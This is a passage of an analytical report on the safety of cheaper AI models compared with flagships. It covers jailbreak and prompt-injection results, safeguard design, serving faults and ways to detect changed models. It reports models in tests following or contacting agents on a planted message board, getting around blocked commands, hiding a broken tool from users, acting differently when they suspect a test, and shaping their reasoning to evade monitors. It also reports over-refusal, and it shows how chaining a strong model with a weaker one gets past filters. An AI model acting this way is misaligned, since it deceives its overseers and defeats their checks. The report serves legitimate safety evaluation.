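| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

Astra did better than GPT-6 Sol on all five subjects, and Sol did better than Luna on four. Luna, the cheapest model, gave unsafe help in 26.2% of attacks on high-risk biology, almost ten times Astra's 2.7%. The 95% confidence intervals extend only a few percentage points either side, too narrow for chance to explain the gap.

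The difference almost disappears on undisguised requests. When asked directly for help causing severe biological harm, Astra and GPT-6 Sol both answered safely 99.8% of the time and Luna 98.5%. This suggests that the cheaper models learn what to refuse nearly as well as the flagship, but are less reliable at refusing it when the request takes an unfamiliar form. Howe and colleagues found a similar pattern in much smaller models, with larger classifiers keeping more of their resistance when an attack changed slightly. Half of OpenAI's jailbreaks came from an attacker whose output it had not used in training, so Astra can't have memorised them all.

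Luna's good result on cybersecurity may be misleading. OpenAI warns that some of Luna's higher scores may come from a tendency to refuse even legitimate requests. Luna wrongly refused 4.2% of harmless biology questions, compared with 3.6% for GPT-6 Sol, 2.2% for Astra and 1.1% for GPT-5.6 Luna. A model that refused everything would resist every jailbreak, so a refusal score means little without knowing how often the model also refuses harmless requests.

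On some tests of misbehaviour, the cheapest model did as well as the flagship or better. In one, models with a browsing task could find a message board where other AI agents seemed to be posting, with instructions to do something unauthorised. In runs where the model found the board, GPT-6 Sol carried out such an action 11% of the time, while Astra and Luna never did. Astra tried to communicate with the other agents in 27% of those runs, and Luna never did. But Luna found the board less often, in 76% of runs compared with at least 96% for the other models.

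GPT-6 Sol is also worse than Astra at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which is good for safety because a model with that ability could hide its plans from a monitor. OpenAI tested this by giving the models instructions such as to alternate between capital and small letters throughout their reasoning. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instructions in 60.9% of cases and GPT-6 Sol in 23.2%. OpenAI did not include Luna in this test.

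### New models and their predecessors

GPT-6 Sol costs half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol and did better on most of OpenAI's safety tests. But the jailbreak table exaggerates the improvement. OpenAI designed the attacks to work on earlier models, and it notes that those models' low scores were to be expected. Suppose 10% of all attacks work on each of two models, and an attack that works on one is no more likely than any other to work on the second. If a tester keeps only the attacks that worked on the old model, the old model will fail on all of them and the new one on about 10%, although the two are equally robust.

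Tests with attackers that adapt to the model's answers over several turns give better evidence. OpenAI developed these attackers separately from the ones it used in training, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna resisted them substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

The new models also behaved better as agents. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a blocked command in 7.3% of runs, mostly by retrying nearly the same command, while GPT-6 Sol never tried. GPT-6 Luna still made some attempts but never succeeded. Neither new model touched the honeypot. When its search tool was broken, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention this in 77.8% of answers, compared with about 5% for GPT-6 Sol. Luna improved less, with its rate falling by a factor of almost three.

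OpenAI designed these situations to provoke bad behaviour. To estimate how the models would behave in everyday work, it replayed 50,319 coding tasks from its own staff with both versions of Sol and had a monitor flag misaligned actions. Serious flags, for actions such as deleting cloud data without permission, fell from 66 to 42. If the two models were equally likely to cause such flags, a difference this large would occur about 2% of the time. Minor flags fell from 19.67% of tasks to 14.80%, but flags for sending data where it shouldn't go (exfiltration) became more common.

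On cybersecurity requests in ordinary chats, however, the share of unsafe answers rose from 1.7% to 4.3% for Sol and from 1.4% to 4.9% for Luna. OpenAI calls these regressions modest and points out that the model's own refusals are only one layer of protection.

Sol's score on HealthBench, a broader medical test than the one for clinicians, fell from 57.0 to 53.2, and Luna's fell from 55.8 to 54.5. OpenAI links this to shorter answers. Sol's average answer shrank from 1,764 characters to 977, leaving out more of the details that graders looked for. The published scores already include a bonus for brevity, worth about six points for a 977-character answer, but OpenAI had not calibrated the bonus for answers that short. Of the losses, this one looks most like a side effect of saving money, since shorter answers cost less to produce. But OpenAI doesn't say it shortened them for that reason,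 and many users may prefer shorter answers.

Anthropic's cheapest line shows an even larger change between generations. These are its results for two tests, one with up to 15 attempts at prompt injection and one with harmful coding requests:

| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 5.5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful prompt injections | 83.2% | 7.1% | 1.0% |
| Harmful coding requests refused | 66.6% | 84.3% | 81.0% |

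If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the injection rates would imply that about 11% of attempts succeed against Haiku 4.5, 0.5% against Haiku 5.5 and 0.07% against Opus 5.5. Haiku 5.5 is therefore much safer than Haiku 4.5 to use with untrusted web pages, but a customer who switches from Opus 5.5 to Haiku 5.5 to save money gives attackers a better chance. The two newer models are about equally good at refusing harmful coding requests.

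Anthropic's middle line, Sonnet, has improved less steadily. Anthropic judged that Sonnet 5 posed a higher alignment risk, meaning a risk of harm from the model's own misbehaviour, than earlier Sonnets. Sonnet 5.5 did not beat Sonnet 5 on the honesty test, although it did beat Opus 5.5.

### Models that recognise a test

Haiku 4.5 had a low score for misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests, but it often recognised that it was being tested, and a model may behave better when it does. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of tests overall, but recognises half of them and behaves perfectly in those. It then misbehaves in 4% of the other half, which is the better guide to real use. The 2% figure would be right if recognising a test made no difference to the model's behaviour, but the score alone can't show whether it did.

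OpenAI looked for the same problem in its replay of staff coding tasks. GPT-6 Sol's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 4.76% of tasks, compared with 2.56% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI then removed every task on which GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol or Astra had shown such signs. GPT-6 Sol still had about 37% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, almost the same reduction as before. The check would miss any suspicion that a model didn't write down.

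Astra showed signs of suspecting it was being tested in 8.83% of the tasks, nearly twice the rate of GPT-6 Sol. If suspicion improves behaviour, it raises the flagship's scores more than the cheaper variant's. The flagship's real advantage may then be smaller than the difference in scores, or the cheaper variant may even behave better.

### The October update and users under 18

The largest published losses came with a new version of GPT-6 Sol and Luna in October. OpenAI's standards for teenagers forbid a model to encourage emotional dependence, to present itself as a substitute for real relationships or to engage in romantic role-play. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the August versions that ran in ChatGPT, was the first to include separate tests for users under 18. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the card for the October update, three of the scores were much lower:

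| Test for users under 18 | GPT-5.6, August | GPT-6, October |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance, Sol | 92.1% | 77.0% |
| Emotional reliance, Luna | 92.7% | 73.4% |
| Sexual content, Luna | 98.4% | 90.4% |

Sol's failure rate on emotional reliance almost tripled, from 7.9% to 23.0%, and Luna's rose from 7.3% to 26.6%. Luna's failure rate on sexual content rose sixfold, from 1.6% to 9.6%. But the October models made fewer factual errors and resisted jailbreaks better, so an average over all the tests could have hidden these increases.

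OpenAI replied that the prompts were deliberately hard, that the automated grader was oversensitive and that the tests left out an extra filter for teenagers. Hard prompts make the scores lower than they would be in ordinary use, but the August models were also tested on hard prompts and scored much higher, so the difficulty doesn't explain the drop.

An oversensitive grader could explain the fall, but only if it treated the two models differently. If 5% of Sol's answers on emotional reliance were truly unacceptable in both versions, the grader would have wrongly flagged about 3% of the August model's acceptable answers and 19% of the October model's. That could happen if the October model writes in a warmer tone that the grader misclassifies as encouraging dependence. OpenAI could check this by having people grade a sample of answers from both models without knowing which model wrote each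 one.

The filter affects what teenagers see, but it doesn't make the model safer. It probably also works better for sexual content, which a filter can often detect in a single message, than for emotional dependence, which can build up over weeks of messages that each look harmless.

An outside test of ChatGPT with its teen protections switched on found a similar difference. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, from the Youth AI Safety Institute at the advocacy group Common Sense Media, used more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched its teen mode in August. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play but still talked like a friend when teenagers treated it like a person. The institute published the results on the day of OpenAI's October update, so they describe earlier models. They still suggest that the teen protections address Luna's result on sexual content better than they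 address either model's result on emotional reliance.

The losses appeared after the September price cut. At its first release, GPT-6 Sol scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six under-18 categories, including emotional reliance, and Luna scored higher than its predecessor in five. The October results may therefore come from something OpenAI changed in the two weeks between the releases. They may also reflect different test conditions, since OpenAI had measured the August models at their lowest reasoning settings. Luna's October scores may already be out of date, because OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a further update to that model, dated 29 October.

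### Why the scores don't isolate the effect of price

No one can attribute these results to lower prices, because the September price cuts came with newly trained models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* lists alignment among the improvements that the new models' training carried over from Astra.

Astra costs more than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol costs less, so comparing the three partly separates the effect of price from that of model generation. The two new models' scores usually moved in the same direction from GPT-5.6 Sol's. Resistance to high-risk biology jailbreaks rose from 5.8% to 97.3% in Astra and 85.8% in GPT-6 Sol. Unsafe answers to cybersecurity chats rose from 1.7% to 3.0% in Astra and 4.3% in GPT-6 Sol. The new models' shared training is a better explanation for both changes than price, which should have moved their scores in opposite directions.

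The remaining differences between Astra and GPT-6 Sol don't isolate the effect of price either. GPT-6 Sol, the cheaper model, may be smaller, have had less training or run with different settings, and OpenAI hasn't published enough to show which of these explains the differences. If GPT-6 Sol resists fewer jailbreaks because it is smaller, more safety training might close part of the gap without raising the cost of serving it. Its low serving cost would not be the cause if it had less safety training.

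GPT-6.1 Terra, released in October, was also both cheaper and much more capable than GPT-5.6 Terra. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra*, it costs half as much per token and, at medium reasoning effort, scored 15 points higher on Agents' Last Exam at about a third of the cost.

OpenAI changes its tests nearly as often as its models. It retired the test of injections through search and function calls after GPT-5.6 because recent models scored too well for it to be informative, so the scores in the first table, where Terra did better than Sol, have no GPT-6 equivalent. In September, OpenAI revised five of its alignment tests and reran Astra on the new versions. The October card and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra, include a deception test missing from the September results. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies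 many of the September tests to GPT-6.1 Terra, so that model is easier to compare with GPT-6 Sol and Luna than with the Terra it replaced.

The best opportunity to test whether the way a developer serves a model affects its safety scores came in July, when OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% three weeks after releasing it. In early August, OpenAI's coding tool Codex still used the July version. If OpenAI had repeated its safety tests on that version after the cut, any difference would have come from how it served the model or from chance. The September card lists health scores for GPT-5.6 Luna, but they match July's exactly, down to the average number of characters per answer, so OpenAI apparently copied them.

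A developer could run this experiment whenever it changes how it serves a model, and judge the result with a non-inferiority test. Measuring the effect of a smaller network would cost far more, because the developer would have to train models of two sizes with the same data and safety training. But a developer that already trains a large and a small model in each generation would only need to train both the same way and publish their results side by side.

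## What outside tests and failure reports show after release

### The price cut on o3

An earlier OpenAI price cut came closer to that experiment, because an outside tester repeated an old test afterwards. In June 2025, OpenAI cut the price of its reasoning model o3 by 80%, from $10 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens to $2 and $8 (Willison, 2025). In its developer forum announcement, *O3 is 80% cheaper and introducing o3-pro* (edwinarbus, 2025), OpenAI attributed the cut to a more efficient inference stack and said the model was exactly the same. Ted Sanders, a research manager at OpenAI, added that the company had not quantized o3 or changed its weights (quoted in Willison, 2025). He said OpenAI gives a changed model a new name, except for chatgpt-4o-latest.

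The non-profit ARC Prize checked part of this. In its ARC-AGI puzzles, a model sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. In April 2025, o3 solved 41% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI*. ARC Prize retested o3 after the price cut and saw no difference, BleepingComputer reported in *ChatGPT o3 API 80 percent price drop has no impact on performance* (2025).

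The retest supports OpenAI's account, but it could only have detected a large drop in accuracy. If both runs used the same 100 semi-private puzzles and the model solves 53% of them, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between two independent runs is about ±14 percentage points. Reusing the same puzzles narrows that interval, but the retest could still miss a drop of a few points. ARC Prize also didn't test refusals, which can weaken even when accuracy doesn't change.

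o3's scores had changed far more before it went on sale. A version called o3-preview, which ARC Prize tested in December 2024, scored 76% with limited computing power and 88% without the limit. The version that OpenAI released four months later was a different model and ran with less computing power.

### Independent measurements of GPT-6 Sol and Luna

After the September 2026 price cut, outsiders could only compare the old product with the new one. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same benchmarks on all the major models, combines the results into an Intelligence Index and records what each task cost. Its figures in *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) give this comparison:

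| Model | Index score compared with GPT-5.6 Sol | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | $1.99 |
| GPT-6 Sol | +1 | $1.05 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +5 | $0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | +6 | $3.26 |

GPT-6 Sol was about as capable as its predecessor and cost 47% less per task. Halving the price per token alone would have cut the cost to $1.00, so the new model used slightly more tokens or a more expensive mix of them.

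GPT-6.1 Sol produced 10 to 30% more output than GPT-6 Sol, but its tasks cost 31% less, even though the list prices for fresh input and output were the same. The saving must have come from input, because OpenAI had halved the price of text read from the cache. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol produced about 15,000 output tokens per task. If it still produced that many in September, output accounted for only $0.30 of the $1.99, and most of the rest was for input. For this kind of work, the price of cached text can matter more than the output price that developers advertise.

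The only independent sign of a decline is GPT-6 Luna's launch-day score on Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index, which tests models inside coding tools. It was two points below GPT-5.6 Luna's, according to Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Sol and Luna* (2026). OpenAI's own benchmarks showed Luna improving, as Franzen reported. Two points is a small difference on this index, where GPT-6.1 Sol scored three points higher at the second-highest effort setting than at the highest, although more reasoning would normally help. Luna may have become slightly worse at coding, but it would take repeated runs of both versions to tell.

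Artificial Analysis also measures one kind of reliability with its hallucination rate. Of the questions a model failed to answer correctly, this is the share where it gave a wrong answer instead of responding that it didn't know. The rate was 60% for GPT-6 Sol and 54% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

A model's score also depends on the version of the index. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59 in July and 47 in September, after Artificial Analysis revised the index. A one-point gain for GPT-6 Sol could easily disappear or grow if the index used different tests.

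OpenAI replaces models faster than outsiders can study them in depth. GPT-6 Sol was the current version for seven days. In November, GPT-6.2 Sol gained another two points at the same price, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). A month-long safety study would have described a version of Sol that most customers were no longer choosing.

### How outsiders detect a changed model

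Without dated version names, customers have only OpenAI's word that "GPT-6 Sol" refers to a fixed model. One strange answer doesn't show that the model has changed, because its outputs are partly random. To detect a change, outsiders need many answers to the same prompts and a way to tell whether two sets of answers came from the same model.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed such a method in *Model Equality Testing* (2024):

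1. The tester sends the same prompts repeatedly to the service and to a trusted copy of the model.
2. A similarity score k compares pairs of answers, for example by counting the positions at which they have the same character.
3. If x and x′ are answers from the trusted copy and y and y′ are answers from the service, the difference between the two sources is the average of k(x, x′) plus the average of k(y, y′), minus twice the average of k(x, y).
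4. The tester shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recalculates the difference. If hardly any shuffle gives a value as large as the real one, the two sources differ.

Suppose the trusted copy answers "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40%, while the service gives each answer 50% of the time. Two answers from the trusted copy agree 52% of the time. Two answers from the service agree 50% of the time, and so do one answer from each. The difference is 0.52 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.02. It would be zero if both had the same probabilities.

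With about ten answers per prompt, the test detected a typical alteration, such as quantization or extra training, 77% of the time. The researchers then tried it on companies that hosted four of Meta's open Llama models in summer 2024. Of 31 services, 11 gave answers with different probabilities than Meta's released weights did. The test doesn't show whether the altered versions were worse or whether the companies altered them on purpose.

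A tester can't get a trusted copy of a commercial model such as GPT-6 Sol, but can instead save answers from the service and compare later answers with them. This only works if the tester started before the change, which is why ARC Prize's April scores were useful in June.

A company could also save money by secretly sending only some requests to a cheaper model. If it sent 10% of them, every difference in the answers' probabilities would be a tenth as large as if it sent them all. The measure above depends on the squares of those differences, so it would shrink to a hundredth, and the tester would need roughly a hundred times as many answers to detect the switch. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai et al., 2025) found that tests based on text alone struggle to detect partial substitution and quantization.

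Some services also report token probabilities, which give a tester much more information than the text does. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin and colleagues requested one token per query and compared its average log-probabilities over time. The method could detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. It doesn't work on services that hide the probabilities.

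### Moonshot's tests of companies that host Kimi

The Chinese developer Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi models, and many companies sell access to them. Users complained that Kimi K2 handled tools worse on some of these services than on Moonshot's own. In 2025, Moonshot published the K2 Vendor Verifier, which sends the same few thousand requests to each company and compares the results with those from Moonshot's service.

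The verifier checks whether the hosted model calls a tool on the same requests as the official one. Suppose the official service calls a tool on 500 requests and another host on 450, of which 400 are the same. The F1 score, which falls with both missed and extra calls, is 2 × 400/(500 + 450), or 84%. Even a faithful host won't score 100%, because the official service would make some different choices if run again. The verifier also counts calls that break the required format, which some hosts produced and the official service did not.

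Moonshot's advice to the hosts suggests that many of these faults were accidental. Moonshot told them to update their serving software, correct how they labelled earlier tool calls in the conversation, and make the software enforce the required format. A host could make any of these mistakes while running the full-precision model. Moonshot competes with the companies it tests, but it published the test code so they can run it themselves.

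### Why an unchanged model gives different answers

Many services let customers set the model to always choose the most probable token, which should make its answers repeatable. The answers still vary, mainly because of batching. The software that runs a model often splits its sums differently for different batch sizes, and, as with rewritten kernels, changing the order of additions changes the rounding. For example, with three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A customer's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service.

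*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, measured how much a model's answers to the same prompt can vary. Researchers asked a large Qwen model 1,000 times to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman. The model always chose the most probable token, yet it gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 said that Feynman was born in Queens and eight said New York City. Once two answers differ by one token, the rest of the text can differ too.

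The researchers rewrote the software to add numbers in the same order at every batch size, and all 1,000 answers became identical. But in a speed test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26. A developer that wants to cut serving costs therefore has little reason to make its model's answers repeatable.

Because of this variation, an auditor can't just look for answers that don't match. Comparing probabilities is safer, but they may differ slightly if the trusted copy runs on a lightly loaded machine and the service on a busy one. With enough samples, an honest host would then fail any test for exact equality. The auditor can avoid this by measuring how much two honest copies differ on different machines, then checking whether the service differs from the trusted copy by more than that.

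### Anthropic's three faults in 2025

In August 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traced the complaints to three faults in the systems that serve the models:

| Fault | Began | Fixed | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | From 4 September | Sonnet 4 |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | 2 September | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 |
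| Probable tokens lost | Late August | 4 to 12 September | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 |

The routing fault sent ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for inputs of up to a million tokens. At first it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August made it more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The system usually sent a user's follow-up messages to the same server as the first, so some users got many poor answers in a row while others noticed nothing.

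The second fault came from a misconfigured performance optimization on servers that use Google's TPU chips. It sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. A few users who asked questions in English got answers with Thai characters in the middle, and some programmers got code with obvious syntax errors.

The history of the third fault began in December 2024, when engineers found that the most probable token sometimes disappeared from the list of candidates and added a workaround. One part of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and another used 32-bit numbers, so they could identify different tokens as the most probable. In August 2025, the engineers corrected the rounding and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a fault in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. That method returned completely wrong results at certain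 batch sizes, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic switched to an exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

Anthropic had first tested these changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and small groups of users. The tests missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, as the quantized customer service agents in Jang and colleagues' experiments did. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and the three faults together produced complaints that didn't point to any one cause. Anthropic published the full explanation on 17 September, according to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), 43 days after the first fault began. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and promised to run them continuously on the systems that customers use.

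In the postmortem, Anthropic denied that it ever lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. That denial covers only deliberate reductions, and quality can still vary with load by accident. Batch sizes usually depend on how many requests are waiting, so a fault that occurs only at certain batch sizes can appear and disappear as traffic changes. An outsider could compare answers from busy and quiet hours, but the comparison alone wouldn't show whether a difference was deliberate.

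### Claude Code in spring 2026

The complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026 had more to do with efforts to save time and tokens. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* identified three changes behind them. The model weights stayed the same, so these complaints are better evidence about the effects of efficiency measures than any comparison of GPT-6 with GPT-5.6.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort had made the model slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks. A message in the program explained the change, and users could switch back, but most kept the default. Users complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April, having misjudged how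 much they would mind the loss its tests had detected.

A caching fault followed on 26 March. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the cache had usually expired, so the system would have to process the whole history again. To save tokens, Anthropic decided to delete the model's old reasoning once at that point, but a programming error made the system delete it again at every later turn. Claude still had a record of its actions but not the reasoning behind them, so it repeated itself and made odd choices of tools. The deletions also changed text that would otherwise have matched the cache, so the system had to process more of it again. Anthropic believes that this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

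This fault got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests and use by Anthropic's staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause, and fixed it on 10 April. When Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the error but Opus 4.6 did not.

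In the last change, on 16 April, Anthropic told the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of testing had found no drop in performance. Anthropic later ran a wider set of tests, removing lines of the instructions one at a time, and one test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's instructions, and has more of its staff use the same version as the public. It also promised longer trial periods and gradual releases for changes that might make the model less intelligent. It did not publish the share of users affected by the faults. The faults were in Claude Code and two related products and did not affect people who used the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface, so an outside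 tester using that interface would not have detected them.

Anthropic wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models. That is consistent with its change to the default reasoning effort only if "model" means the weights. Anthropic made the change deliberately, to improve the product, and told users about it, but those who kept the default got weaker answers as a result.

### The GPT-5 router

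When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router to send each prompt to one of several variants of the model, with extra reasoning for harder tasks, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT*. The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the router had been broken for part of launch day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He promised to adjust how the router chose, show users which model was answering and make it easier to turn on reasoning manually. Altman repeated the explanation while answering complaints on X and Reddit, according to Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025).

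A routing fault can cause many wrong answers even when every model works as intended. Suppose one prompt in five is hard. The reasoning model answers 90% of hard prompts correctly and the quick model only 50%, while both answer 95% of easy prompts correctly. If the router sends every prompt to the quick model instead of sending the hard ones to the reasoning model, overall accuracy falls from 94% to 86%, and the number of wrong answers more than doubles. Ordinary benchmarks can't detect this because the tester chooses which model to run, which bypasses the router.

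Altman did not explain what broke the switch, how many users it affected or why OpenAI's checks had not prevented it.

### Faults that nobody reports

These accounts can't show how common such faults are. Developers don't publish how many changes they make to their serving systems, so outsiders can't calculate the share that go wrong. The number of published accounts also doesn't show which developer has the most faults, since a company that explains its mistakes in detail will look worse than one that says nothing. Anthropic mentioned the December 2024 fault in its postmortem only because it helped explain a later one.

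User complaints prompted both of Anthropic's investigations, so the published cases are probably biased towards faults that users notice and dislike. A programmer will report broken code or Thai characters in an English answer, but someone who gets help with an attack has no reason to complain. If a change in serving lowered a model's refusal rate for harmful requests from 99% to 98%, the model would answer twice as many of them, and ordinary users would see no difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, a developer would need to test about 2,300 harmful prompts before the change and as many after it, according to the formula for comparing two failure rates.

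## How developers choose and check safeguards for cheaper models

Users are unlikely to report a safeguard that has stopped working, so a developer has to check a cheaper model's safeguards before releasing it. The developer estimates the model's dangerous abilities, compares them with a capability threshold, chooses safeguards to match, and tests those safeguards on the model customers will get. OpenAI and Anthropic both save effort by relying on results from a more expensive model, but at different steps. Anthropic draws many of its conclusions about a cheaper model's abilities from a stronger model. OpenAI measures most of those abilities directly, but has published little about how well the complete set of safeguards works with its cheaper models.

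### One risk level for three models

OpenAI's policy has two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, OpenAI rates a model High if it removes an obstacle to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A Critical model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

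In July 2026, OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High, both in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. Luna cost a fifth as much as Sol, the flagship, at launch, so a much cheaper model can have the same risk level. But the level covers a broad range of capabilities. OpenAI's summary says that Sol and Terra could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but couldn't attack a hardened target from start to finish on their own. The summary doesn't say whether the same is true of Luna.

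OpenAI did not give all three models the same protection. Every conversation passes through two stages:

1. A small, fast classifier decides whether the conversation is about biology and chemistry or about cybersecurity.
2. If it is, a second language model, trained to reason about safety rules, works out which threat on OpenAI's list the answer belongs to, if any. It blocks the answer if the risk is high.

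Sol and Terra also have activation classifiers. When the model's internal signals suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check reads it. The answer then either continues or ends there. These classifiers also help with the first stage, because a conversation goes to the reasoning monitor if any classifier flags it.

Luna therefore has only one kind of classifier that can alert the monitor, while Sol and Terra have two. If each kind detects 90% of dangerous conversations and their misses are independent, 1% get past both, compared with 10% for Luna. If both always miss the same conversations, the second classifier adds nothing. OpenAI hasn't published how often their misses overlap.

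It also doesn't explain why Luna has no activation classifiers. These classifiers need little extra computation because they reuse values the model already computes, so Luna's low price is not an obvious reason to omit them. But OpenAI has to train and tune them separately for each model, and it may have judged that Luna was not dangerous enough to justify the work. It describes the safeguards as adapted to each model's abilities.

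### Tests that OpenAI ran on the flagship

OpenAI tested the two-stage system on difficult examples chosen or checked by experts and staff. The system flagged 94.8% of the dangerous biology examples and 80.6% of the dangerous cybersecurity ones. Checking only the model's answers caught 79.8% of the cybersecurity examples, so also checking the user's prompts added less than a percentage point. Ordinary misuse is probably easier to spot than these test examples.

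OpenAI published one set of figures for all three models, even though Luna's first stage is different. If the figures describe the version with activation classifiers, Luna's could be lower.

The published attack results are also about Sol. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-chip time to search for universal jailbreaks, which work unchanged on many harmful requests. It tried the best one on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks that take hundreds of steps. With the filters' blocking switched off, Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced its abilities. With blocking switched on, the attack succeeded on 10% of the tasks at first and on none after OpenAI improved the safeguards.

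Whether this protects Luna depends on what OpenAI fixed. An improvement to the reasoning monitor would help all three models, but one to Sol's activation classifiers or refusal training would not help Luna. OpenAI doesn't say which safeguard it improved. It reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing, often within hours, and expected to find more. An attacker with a choice of three models would presumably try the one with the fewest filters.

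OpenAI also left the cheaper models out of some behavioural tests. Its simulation of ordinary ChatGPT use covered only Sol. In the GPT-6 generation, OpenAI replayed its staff's coding tasks with Astra and Sol but published no results for Luna. It also left Luna out of the tests of whether a model can control what it writes in its reasoning, as it had in earlier generations. Monitors rely on that reasoning, and without these tests nobody outside OpenAI knows how much a monitor could learn from Luna's.

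Reasoning effort also matters for these tests. For its *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, OpenAI tested dangerous abilities at maximum effort and safe behaviour at the lowest. This makes sense if more reasoning makes a model both more capable and better behaved, because each test then covers the worse case. But it could miss problems in a model that behaves worse when it reasons for longer.

### Retrying a blocked request on a weaker model

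OpenAI says Sol's cybersecurity filters block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models, but they also stop some legitimate work. Users of ChatGPT and Codex can therefore resend a blocked prompt to a less capable model. This makes the weaker model part of the safety design, because it receives requests that the stronger model's filters blocked.

Retrying a blocked prompt on a weaker model makes sense if most blocked users are harmless and the weaker model can't help the others much. But the retry only helps harmless users if the weaker model's safeguards are looser, since otherwise it would block the prompt again. The developer then has to be sure that the model is too weak to be dangerous on these requests. OpenAI doesn't name the models it uses for retries. If they include Terra or Luna, a blocked request may go to another model with a High rating.

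A weaker model may also be dangerous in combination with the stronger one. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps, of which Sol's filters block two. Sol completes each of the other steps 95% of the time, and the weaker model completes any step 60% of the time:

- **Sol alone** can't finish, because of the two blocked steps.
- **The weaker model alone** finishes in 0.6^20 of attempts, or about one in 27,000.
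- **Both together** finish in 0.95^18 × 0.6^2 of attempts, or about 14%.

Testing the weaker model on whole attacks would show that it is almost harmless, and testing Sol with its filters would show that the filters work. Neither test would reveal the 14%. The example assumes that the weaker model's own safeguards let the two steps through.

OpenAI defends against this with automated systems that also look for unsafe patterns across conversations. It can restrict or ban the account of anyone who repeatedly tries to chain exploits together. For this defence to work here, the review has to combine the same person's requests to both models. A developer could test that by giving professional attackers access to the whole product line instead of one model at a time.

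### GPT-6 Sol and Luna after Astra's Critical rating

When GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical level in September, OpenAI added protections that GPT-5.6 did not have. OpenAI now monitors Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever the model uses tools for a customer, which takes significant computing power. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that a group of testers would get the most advanced cybersecurity abilities first, and vetted defenders later.

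GPT-6 Sol and Luna came out 19 days after Astra. The flagship's rating couldn't show that they were below Critical, so OpenAI tested both separately:

| Cybersecurity test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
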